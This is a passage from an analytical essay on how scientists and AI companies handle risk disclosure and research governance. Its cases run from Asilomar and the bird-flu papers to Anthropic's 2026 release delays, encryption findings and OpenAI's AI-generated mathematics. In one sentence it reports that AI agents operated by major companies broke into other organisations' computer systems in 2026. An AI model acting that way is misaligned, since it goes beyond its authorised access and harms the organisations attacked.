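That is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that worry about one danger drives out worry about another. It is less relevant to institutions. Legislatures have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money, and warnings could divert both without changing how worried anyone is about bias.

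Critics also say the warnings are advertising, because a system that could end civilisation must be extremely powerful. An essay in Undark asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that warning of a hypothetical threat takes less sacrifice than fixing present harms. *AI and the falling sky* points to conflicts of interest when technology leaders run the ethical debate.

The best evidence of a company's motive for issuing warnings would be internal documents showing that it chose them to attract customers or investors. Without such documents, actions that require a company to give something up are more informative than its statements. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, citing possible misuse, and critics called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November. The delay is consistent with either concern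 about misuse or a wish for publicity, because OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 and lost little by waiting.

Lobbying is more revealing. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to create a licensing agency for powerful AI. The next month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law. A company that asks for regulation but resists particular rules may have good objections to them, but a company that only wanted to look responsible would do the same. Licensing could also benefit large companies by keeping out smaller competitors.

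Other evidence suggests that the warnings did not begin as advertising, though a sincere belief can still become useful to a business. Alan Turing speculated in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, decades before companies sold chatbots. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, before OpenAI was founded.

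Researchers could test whether warnings of catastrophe help sell a product without knowing the company's motives. They could show buyers and investors the same product with and without such a warning, and compare what they would pay. Experiments on the affect heuristic suggest that ordinary customers would see a dangerous product as less useful, but investors might see the danger as a sign that the product is powerful. Even if the warnings raised sales, they could still be true.

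### Survey experiments and years of experience

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and many concerned fictional products. Participants read one message, with no rival company, campaigner or newspaper disputing it, and then reported what they would do. Stedtnitz and colleagues note that their participants were relatively educated and willing to get vaccinated, and that the study measured intentions rather than decisions. The experiments are fairly good evidence of which of two messages works better at first, but much weaker evidence of how ten years of disclosures would affect trust.

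Denmark's experience with the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, suggests that an accurate message that works in an experiment may fail against months of personal stories. After the vaccine was introduced in 2009, more than 80% of Danish girls completed vaccination. From 2013 the media reported on girls who had fallen ill some time after vaccination, and a 2015 television documentary suggested that the vaccine was to blame. Uptake then fell steeply, although no evidence had shown the vaccine to be unsafe. *Vaccination against HPV* reports that health professionals restated the facts but uptake did not recover, so the health authority planned a new campaign with the Danish Medical Association and the Danish Cancer Society.

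Reactions can also fade faster than a single survey would suggest. Vaccine hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points after the suspension of AstraZeneca's vaccine, but the increase mostly lasted only a week, according to *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*.

Long-term records of trust are also hard to interpret. A 2026 poll from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health found that only 50% of Americans trusted the CDC, which is consistent with the experiment on the new wording of the CDC's web page. But that wording can't explain all of the poll's results, because trust in state public health agencies also fell, from 80% to 66% in a year, and opinions of the federal agencies' actions divided along party lines.

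Hospitals offer some of the best long-term evidence. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits. Admitting errors did not produce the increase in lawsuits that hospital lawyers often fear. The study measured lawsuits rather than trust, though, and patients may have responded to the compensation as much as to the disclosure. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years.

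## Reviewing harms before, during and after publication

Michigan's hospitals told patients about errors that had already happened. Scientists have also tried to catch harms earlier, before an experiment begins or while a paper awaits publication, but the right moment is hard to choose. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that people can't foresee most effects of a technology while it is still new and easy to change. By the time they can see the effects, changing it has become slow and expensive. Leaded petrol is an example of this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma. Oil companies could have dropped lead fairly easily in 1925, before anyone could prove the harm, but by the 1970s millions of cars had engines designed for it.

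Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised people to choose technologies they could correct later. But most of the procedures scientists have tried rely on some forecasting. They differ in whether they changed anyone's decision, how much time they took, and whether anyone besides the researchers took part.

### Pausing before the experiments

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg told a summer school in Sicily about joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. About eighty people then discussed the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Berg had planned to put the combined DNA into gut bacteria, but postponed that step after colleagues objected.

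Nobody knew how recombinant DNA, made by joining DNA from different sources, would behave in a living organism. *Trust in Science* reports that scientists worried most about experiments with genes for antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins and DNA from cancer-causing viruses. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments they considered most dangerous until an international meeting could assess the risks. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

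The meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, brought together about 140 people, mostly biologists, along with some lawyers, doctors and journalists. They decided that most of the work could resume under two principles described in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*: researchers should consider containment when they design an experiment, and the strictness of containment should match the estimated risk. The most significant outcome, according to *CRISPR as agent*, was a set of four levels of physical containment. For riskier experiments, the participants also recommended using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the NIH issued rules along these lines for the research it funded.

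The NIH began to ease the rules in the late 1970s as the evidence improved. In one test, researchers fed and injected mice with bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice did not catch the virus. By 1982, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, and the NIH's advisory committee had less to do. The committee soon began reviewing gene therapy.

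The pause lasted about seven months, although the riskier experiments had to wait nearly two years for the NIH's rules. Some scientists had already objected to such delays. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier meeting at Asilomar that precautions would reduce the number of research grants and delay the control of cancer. Black thought scientists who believed in that goal should accept some risk, even if five or ten people died.

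The rules slowed some teams down. In 1978 a Harvard group trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take the work to a British military laboratory with the highest level of containment, and ended up with a rat gene by mistake. Its competitors at Genentech and a Californian hospital succeeded that year by building the human gene from chemicals, a method the rules restricted much less. The FDA approved their insulin in 1982, eight years after Berg's letter. That is fast for a new kind of medicine, so the pause probably didn't hold the field back by much. The worst fears turned out to be wrong, but finding that out justified a delay of up to two years.

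Asilomar's main weakness was that few outsiders took part. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, and people who lived near the laboratories had no say. In July 1976, after Harvard planned a new containment laboratory, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work and appointed a panel of residents. The panel, chaired by the owner of a heating-oil business, questioned scientists for months and then recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards. This second pause also lasted about seven months. Since the residents largely agreed with the scientists, including the public from the start might have avoided the second delay.

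In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to stop a technology at a much earlier stage. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms use the same forms, and a mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite ones. The scientists warned in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages, that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that natural predators might not keep them in check. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror-image bacteria or fund such work unless compelling evidence showed that it was safe.

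The warning changed at least some decisions, because several of the scientists who wrote it had been working towards mirror-image cells and gave up that goal. Few benefits have been lost so far. The scientists thought that nobody could make such a bacterium for at least a decade, and chemists can still make individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. But because the warning came so early, the danger is hard to confirm. Researchers could test the risks of recombinant DNA on mice, but nobody can test a mirror-image bacterium without first creating one. A pause that depends on such evidence could therefore last indefinitely. That would be a serious loss if mirror-image bacteria turned out to have large benefits that the molecules alone could not provide, but nobody has yet identified any such benefits.

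### Making funding depend on a review

Scientists rarely notice a danger as dramatic as a new infectious organism, and most research never prompts an international meeting. Ordinary ethics boards don't make up for the lack of such meetings. Under US federal rules, they should protect study participants but should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results. A board might therefore check that volunteers agreed to the use of their photographs in a face-recognition project, but ignore how police could use the finished software.

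Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review to consider those wider effects. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021), who set it up, describe its first year in *Ethics and Society Review*. Researchers who applied to one of the university's AI grant programmes had to write a short statement of how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of academics from several disciplines read the statements and could ask for changes. Researchers received no money until they completed the review.

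The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for further discussion of all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually approved them all. The problems it raised most often included harm to minority groups, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again.

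Those are good results for a procedure that took so little time, but they depend on about 26 people's accounts of their own work. The people who ran the review also evaluated it, and there was no comparison group of grant applicants who did not go through it. With so few answers, the true share who changed their design could be from 37% to 77%. Still, a researcher who has not yet collected any data can easily change a plan, and has a strong reason to listen to a panel that controls the money. A panel of academics may still miss harms that would be obvious to the people affected.

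### Reviews at publication

By the time a paper is ready, the researchers have spent their funding and have a career interest in publishing. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, submitted papers on altered bird flu viruses that spread more easily between laboratory mammals. They hoped the work would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. That December an American government advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details, which it feared someone could misuse.

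In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting attended mainly by flu specialists favoured publishing the papers in full. The advisory board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

The dispute delayed publication by about half a year, and the journals eventually published most of what the board had wanted to withhold. There was also no established way to send those details only to the health officials who needed them. In a more lasting change, the American government began to require reviews of similar projects before funding them.

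In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried a lighter kind of review by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. Researchers submitting purely theoretical work could write that the question did not apply. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2021) examined a sample of 300 statements and found that some described specific harms to specific people, while others were vague. *AI Ethics Statements* (Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all of the roughly 1,900 accepted papers. It also found large differences in how seriously researchers took the task, and recommended better incentives and clearer guidance.

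Authors short of time had little reason to write a good impact statement, because reviewers could not reject a paper just for having a poor one. NeurIPS also sent a few papers with serious ethical problems to specialists for separate review, and rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on those grounds. By contrast, it is hard to find a paper that changed because of its impact statement.

In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that takes much less time to complete. It asks authors, among other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects. The question may remind some authors of a problem they had overlooked, but it comes too late for them to redesign the research, and they can answer "no" without being rejected for it. Stanford's researchers had to answer to a panel before they received funding, which probably explains much of the difference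 in results.

### Releasing AI models in stages

A company can also release a technology gradually and watch for harm along the way. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four increasingly large versions over nine months. They ranged from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing GPT-2's text was and how extremists might use the model. When OpenAI released the largest version, it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

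Delaying the full release of GPT-2 gave people some time to prepare and had few drawbacks, but OpenAI did not fully control how long the delay lasted. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the largest model, which they estimated took about $50,000 of computing. The trial also provides little evidence about dangerous systems, because GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much harm however OpenAI released it.

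Anthropic's delays in 2026 concern far more capable models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described them on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). News reports sometimes confused the measures, which apply at different stages:

| What Anthropic delayed | Length of delay | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models, the most capable ones | Until its filters against misuse improve | Customers using a model to do harm |
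| Full internal use of one frontier model | While staff continued testing and strengthened controls | The model's behaviour inside the company |
| Pretraining of the next model, the first and largest stage of training | At least six weeks | Theft of the model, or faults in its alignment |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment | AI improving AI without human guidance |

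Quotations in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) show that Anthropic paused the release because it had tested its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests, and judged them not good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the pretraining delay as a precaution rather than a response to an incident. Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary.

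It is less clear that the delays will slow AI much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would have more effect if developers kept it up for every new model, postponing AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls these figures highly uncertain.

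In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Waiting 14 days for each would add at most 12 weeks, which is very little time to solve a problem on which everyone's survival might depend. Anthropic's release pause lasts until the filters are good enough, but the 14-day wait ends on a fixed date, so it helps only if two weeks of testing can reveal a serious fault and the company then acts on it.

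Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors do not seem to have minded. They may have expected the delay to cost the company little, or valued a reputation for caution. Johnson notes that the announcement came less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters had turned against AI, so besides its safety reasons, the company had commercial and political reasons to look careful.

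Anthropic made all of these decisions itself. It has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to that of its employees, which should make it harder to hide a problem. But the evaluators cannot necessarily stop a release if they find one. Amodei wants the government to be able to stop releases, and Lifland agrees but argues that a much longer pause is needed.

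### Publishing or withholding weaknesses in encryption

When an AI model makes a discovery, the company has to decide what to do with the discovery as well as the model. Most mathematical proofs that AI companies published in 2026 could hardly hurt anyone, but a result about encryption might expose people's messages and bank accounts. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data using mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two American standards based on it, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are meant to resist future quantum computers.

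One paper described a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice those standards use. Anthropic had shown the results to several cryptographers two weeks earlier, on 16 November, and their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its assessment on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack is far from practical because it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with over 300 digits, even against the weakest versions of the standards. The panel expected researchers to improve the attack, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards because quantum computers could break the older systems with much less effort.

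The panel's advice probably mattered more to the people using encryption than to Anthropic, since the panel did not report asking for any change to the papers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, already uses ML-KEM. Without an assessment on the day, some organisations might have panicked and abandoned a sound standard. But the two weeks of secrecy also let rumours spread while the cryptographers worked, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, an older system still in wide use.

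CIRG has 21 members, nearly all of them academic cryptographers or computer scientists. Some, such as Vadim Lyubashevsky, who helped design both standards under attack, have a stake in the answer. Few other people could have judged the mathematics in two weeks, and a member who played down a real weakness would risk embarrassment when others read the papers. Banks, hospitals and ordinary users had no seats on the panel, but they could at least read its reasons.

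On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both companies also moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

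Withholding the methods makes sense if attackers could use them before organizations replace their vulnerable systems. The lattice attack was too slow for criminals to use, so Anthropic could publish it safely. But days earlier, CIRG had urged AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they had put in. Outside cryptographers can't check how serious the withheld weaknesses are, or how soon someone else might find them. For now, the public has to rely on two AI companies and the US government, and most Americans have little confidence in either companies or the government to handle AI well.

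## Should attention to harms come before research announcements?

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods for attacking encryption because criminals could have used them. Most research results are not dangerous in that way, but announcing them can still hurt people, and researchers disagree about when to address those harms. Supporters of "harms first" want researchers to address the likely harms to society before they announce a result, while supporters of "harms alongside" want them to do so in the announcement and in the work that follows it. The disagreement became a public dispute in 2026, when OpenAI began publishing AI solutions to open problems in mathematics faster than mathematicians could read them.

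### The dispute over AI results in mathematics

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 2 June, before the largest of these releases. Sixteen researchers wrote it over eight months after a conference in Leiden, the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The researchers warned that AI can produce wrong proofs that look right, which makes more work for reviewers, and that it often reuses published ideas without citing the people who had them. They also objected to companies announcing results in press releases, often without a paper that anyone could check. The public might then take a solved problem as evidence that a commercial product reasons well in general. The researchers expected students and early-career mathematicians to suffer most.

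The declaration asked mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to consider whether protecting the values of their field might be worth a delay in getting results, but it did not call for a halt. It said companies working with mathematicians should meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of each other. It also said governments should regulate the industry and pay for computers that the industry does not control.

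About two months later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved, or made substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). The company expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effect on these fields, including those who had signed the Leiden Declaration, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each solution, but not how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them.

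On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a protest, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argued that a famous problem is valuable mainly for what people learn while solving it. Advisers often choose problems that will develop a student's skills, and mathematicians discuss and simplify a new proof for years until it can go into a textbook. The medallists warned that if companies produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, the field could lose the understanding that the answers were supposed to bring. Hurried announcements also leave no time to credit earlier work. The medallists called for urgent action by mathematicians, AI companies and society, but did not say what any of them should do. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the protest by 22 September, according to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer,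 2026).

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians preferred to form an independent group of nine unpaid members, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Hairer, who had also signed the protest, thought AI companies might ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. But he also thought mathematicians could hardly complain about how companies published results if they refused to say how to do it better.

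On 21 September, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The model had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. The group's task was urgent because OpenAI had not yet released the other solutions, so a student working on an open problem had reason to wonder whether the model had already solved it.

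The advisory group collected more than 600 replies from mathematicians and published its advice on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It then asks companies that already have significant results to release them responsibly and as soon as possible. The two requests are compatible because the first concerns further testing and the second concerns results that already exist. If a company withholds a solution, other people go on working on a problem that has already been solved.

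The group's conditions for a responsible release were detailed. Companies should:

- search the literature and cite earlier work, even if the model found the same ideas independently
- write each proof in ordinary mathematical style and deposit it in an archive that no AI company controls
- publish the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and a summary of the model's reasoning for each result
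- say how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve
- pay for the work of understanding the results, with existing non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money

*Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) reports that the recommendations also call for fair access to the technology, so that science does not split into tiers.

OpenAI released its more than 350 results a week later, on 6 October. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University thought one of them would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that mathematicians were split between excitement and alarm, and that OpenAI later corrected or withdrew some of the papers.

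The release followed part of the advice. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company published statistics on attempted problems, estimates of computing time and many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences. But it gave only ten summaries of the model's reasoning, used its own online repository while it looked for alternatives, and said the citations and writing would improve in future releases. Although the group had asked it to stop testing internal models on mathematics, OpenAI planned to continue, arguing that this would help it develop better tools for scientists sooner.

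The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) replied the next day that mathematicians had not asked for the work, and that OpenAI had ignored the central point of the advice it claimed to follow. The association called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

On 26 October, OpenAI changed its procedure for three new results, including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company had asked outside experts, whom it called shepherds, to organise groups to study the results and advise on how to release them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the model's manuscripts as raw research data that people still have to turn into understanding. The physics group chose to hold back the AI's text and write up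 the result itself, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*. OpenAI admitted that choosing the shepherds gave some people information before others, and Pearl suggests that, taken to extremes, the plan could resemble a film villain doling out water to a thirsty crowd. OpenAI also said it did not seek academic credit for what its internal models discover.

The pressure evidently had some effect. In August, OpenAI published its successes without its failures, but by late October it was consulting specialists before an announcement. It changed how it released results but continued to seek them.

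The evidence of harm consists mainly of predictions by experienced mathematicians. Missing citations are easy to verify, but it will take years to learn whether fewer students enter the field or those who do understand less. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), collected anonymous views on careers, research and the future of the field from graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. These are the people with the most at stake, but a survey of their views cannot show how many jobs or discoveries the field will lose.

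### The case for harms first

A company can delay an announcement, but it cannot undo the effects of one it has already made. *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine 12 years after publishing it, and some parents still believe it. Once a company publishes the solution to a mathematical problem, no student can be the first to solve it.

Withholding a result can also do permanent harm, because a student who spends the autumn on a problem without knowing that OpenAI solved it in September cannot recover that time. Waiting protects people only if the announcement itself would hurt them. In mathematics, much of the damage begins when the company obtains the solution, which explains why the advisory group objected to the testing but wanted prompt publication.

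A second argument for addressing harms first is that people should have a say in decisions that may change their working lives or medical treatment. One of the principles in *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) is that researchers must protect and involve the groups most affected. It is hard to decide who should speak for these groups. The advisory group's nine members are all established researchers, and Hairer concedes that they are not a representative sample of mathematicians.

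People who would benefit from a result are also affected by it. Consulting only those who stand to lose will usually lead to a recommendation to wait. That bias may not matter much for a theorem, but for a cancer drug it would mean leaving out the patients. Consulting people does not mean giving each of them a veto, since almost any important result will upset somebody.

A company that waits to announce a result could also give institutions the time they need to adapt. Journals have to decide how to review proofs that no human wrote, and universities have to decide what a doctoral thesis should contain if a machine can solve the problem in an afternoon.

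But such a wait may have no natural end. The Leiden Declaration took eight months to write and describes AI as it stood in May 2026. OpenAI began training the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem three months after that. If companies had to wait until every journal was ready, journals would have little reason to hurry. A fixed period of notice would be more useful, provided the company named the problems it had solved. OpenAI's announcement of 21 September gave students reason to worry but too little detail to help them change their plans.

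The last argument is that a backlash would delay the technology longer than a pause would. By the break-even rule, a pause shortens the total delay only if it avoids more expected delay than it adds. Thornhill (2026), a *Financial Times* columnist, thinks AI meets that condition. In *Going faster will only slow AI down*, Thornhill argues that an AI disaster is more likely without strict controls, and that it could provoke public fury and excessive regulation. People who want rapid progress would then have caused the slowdown they fear. Thornhill cites Three Mile Island, arguing that public fear after the accident froze the construction of new nuclear plants for the rest of the century.

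Thornhill also answers two objections from people who want AI to go faster. Some say the leading companies secretly want regulation because it would keep out smaller rivals. Thornhill replies that this may be partly true, but that nobody lets drug companies sell untested medicines just because licensing limits competition. Others say the United States must beat China. Thornhill thinks any American lead would be temporary, and cites the analyst Dan Wang's suggestion that China might be happy to let the Americans go first and learn from their early mistakes.

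American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, which weakens the nuclear example. A commenter in the online discussion of *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* also objects that the famous nuclear accidents all involved civilian power, so the comparison leaves out the arms race, in which fear of a rival may have mattered more than fear of an accident. If governments see AI mainly as a weapon, public anger may slow AI less than it slowed nuclear power.

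Thornhill's argument also concerns companies that release powerful systems they cannot fully control. That danger is real, as *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026. A published proof cannot do this, so the risk of a backlash is a much better reason to delay an unsafe product than a research result. In mathematics, the backlash so far is a call for a boycott, which could deprive OpenAI of expert help but would not stop its models from solving problems.

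### The case for harms alongside

People who favor addressing harms alongside research announcements point out that nobody can prepare for every harm in advance, because many appear only when people use a technology. This is half of Collingridge's dilemma, and it is a sound objection to any rule that requires researchers to resolve all harms before they publish.

It does not excuse them from dealing with the harms they can foresee. Four months before OpenAI's October release, the Leiden Declaration had criticized missing citations and announcements without proper papers. AGMAI noted that a company can easily use a language model to search for earlier work and to rewrite a proof so that mathematicians can follow it. A company with the computing power to solve hundreds of open problems can do both before it publishes.

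Another reason to publish early is that it lets outsiders check the work. According to Pearl, after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, some readers worried that the statement checked in Lean was weaker than the one in the original text. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper says. If more people read both, someone will notice any difference sooner.

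A small panel can do some of this checking in private, as cryptographers did in two weeks for Anthropic's four lattice papers. But Pearl puts the October release at 377 results. If a specialist needed 40 hours to understand each one, the collection would take about 15,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. No panel could do that before publication. Publishing everything at once would leave the same work to mathematicians who already have jobs. Releasing a few results at a time, and funding the people who study them, would make checking more realistic.

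Secrecy can also damage trust, as it did between Cruise and its regulators, and mathematicians might reasonably suspect a company that kept solutions to itself. Bans could lead to more secrecy. Alfes and colleagues warn that bans could push AI use into less visible settings or other research communities.

Yet openness did not win over OpenAI's critics in October. The company published far more about its methods and failures than it had in August, but the Association for Human Mathematics called for a boycott the next day. The association mainly objected that OpenAI had done the work at all after mathematicians asked it not to. Publishing more can remove the suspicion that a company is hiding something, but it cannot resolve an objection to the work itself.

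Companies often argue that if they wait, a competitor will publish instead. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics, so OpenAI could not have kept AI out of the field by holding back. But the argument is weaker than it sounds, because if every company makes it, nobody waits. Companies can also agree to wait together, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they withheld their attacks on encryption. And if OpenAI really does not want academic credit for its proofs, it loses little except publicity when a rival publishes one first.

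The most serious argument for publishing early is that delay can harm people who need the result. Axios suggests that AI's progress in mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. It may, but a theorem usually takes a long time to lead to a treatment. The medallists wrote that some mathematical ideas become tools for everyone decades or centuries later. If a proof will take 20 years to reach a hospital, spending two more weeks on its citations will make almost no difference to patients. But the same delay could harm patients when a drug trial has just shown which treatment saves lives.

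### The case for leading with benefits

Both of these positions assume that people hear too little about harms. A third view is that they already hear too much, so researchers and companies should start with the benefits. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow the release of more powerful systems. Afterwards, in September, the writer Andrew Sharp accepted in *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) that anxiety about AI was rational, but described the preceding ten days of debate as absurd and irresponsible. Some supporters of rapid progress go further. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025) describes a movement whose followers often consider technological stagnation more dangerous than uncontrolled advance.

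Several findings support a milder version of this view. In the five American polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Reading about a technology's risks also tends to lower people's opinion of its benefits, so an announcement that lists only harms can mislead people as much as one that lists only benefits. An announcement that lists only harms also leaves out the future patients a new treatment would save.

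Amodei has explained why an AI company might still talk mostly about risks. The essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) gives four reasons:

- Market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, whereas people's decisions can greatly change the risks.
- A company that praises its own technology sounds like a propagandist, or as if it wants to distract people from the drawbacks.
- Leaders who promise a glorious future can come to see themselves as prophets.
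- Talk of distant possibilities sounds like science fiction, so people take it less seriously.

Amodei then devoted most of the essay to the benefits, because he thinks people need hope as well as fear. He suggested, for example, that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

The first reason is weaker than it seems. Market forces did not keep LYMErix on sale when people blamed it for arthritis, and they encouraged British supermarkets to drop GM food. If people distrust a technology enough, its benefits may not arrive unless somebody makes the case for them. The point about propaganda is stronger, but it applies to who speaks, not what they say. A cancer specialist with no shares in an AI company can describe what its system does for patients more credibly than the company's chief executive can.

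The public also may not need to hear more promises. Someone who wants AI to slow down may understand the potential benefits well and still prefer to get them later. According to a Gallup survey that Thornhill cites, 60% of Americans support regulating AI, and only 7% would put fast development ahead of safety rules. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that when Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures AI companies hope to create, people did not find them desirable. If someone dislikes the idea of a future in which AI does all the work and people live on government payments, a more enthusiastic description won't help.

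Specific benefits are probably more persuasive, since Americans in the CBS News poll were hopeful about scientific advances but pessimistic about AI overall. It makes sense to begin an announcement with what a result is for, because readers cannot weigh a harm without knowing what they would get in return. The same announcement should then describe the harms, because many people will not see a later statement.

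### A proof, a drug and a security flaw

Mathematical proofs are rarely urgent. OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, the company had a computer-checked version the next day, and it published both on 26 October. The eight-day wait did the public almost no harm, and a few more days would have been reasonable if OpenAI had used them to improve the citations or to tell people working on the same problem. Waiting several months would have been worse for those people than publishing promptly. Opening the announcement with the proof's benefits would have added little, because nobody yet knows what practical use it will have.

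So attention to harms should accompany the announcement of the proof, which should come after a short wait with a definite purpose. The answer would be different for a proof that exposed a weakness in widely used encryption, because criminals could use it to steal money, even though it would be written in the same notation.

For a medical result, a short wait can cost lives. In June 2020 the RECOVERY trial, run from the University of Oxford, found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, prevented deaths among some patients in hospital with Covid. The full results gave the following death rates after 28 days:

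| Patients' condition at the start | With dexamethasone | With usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
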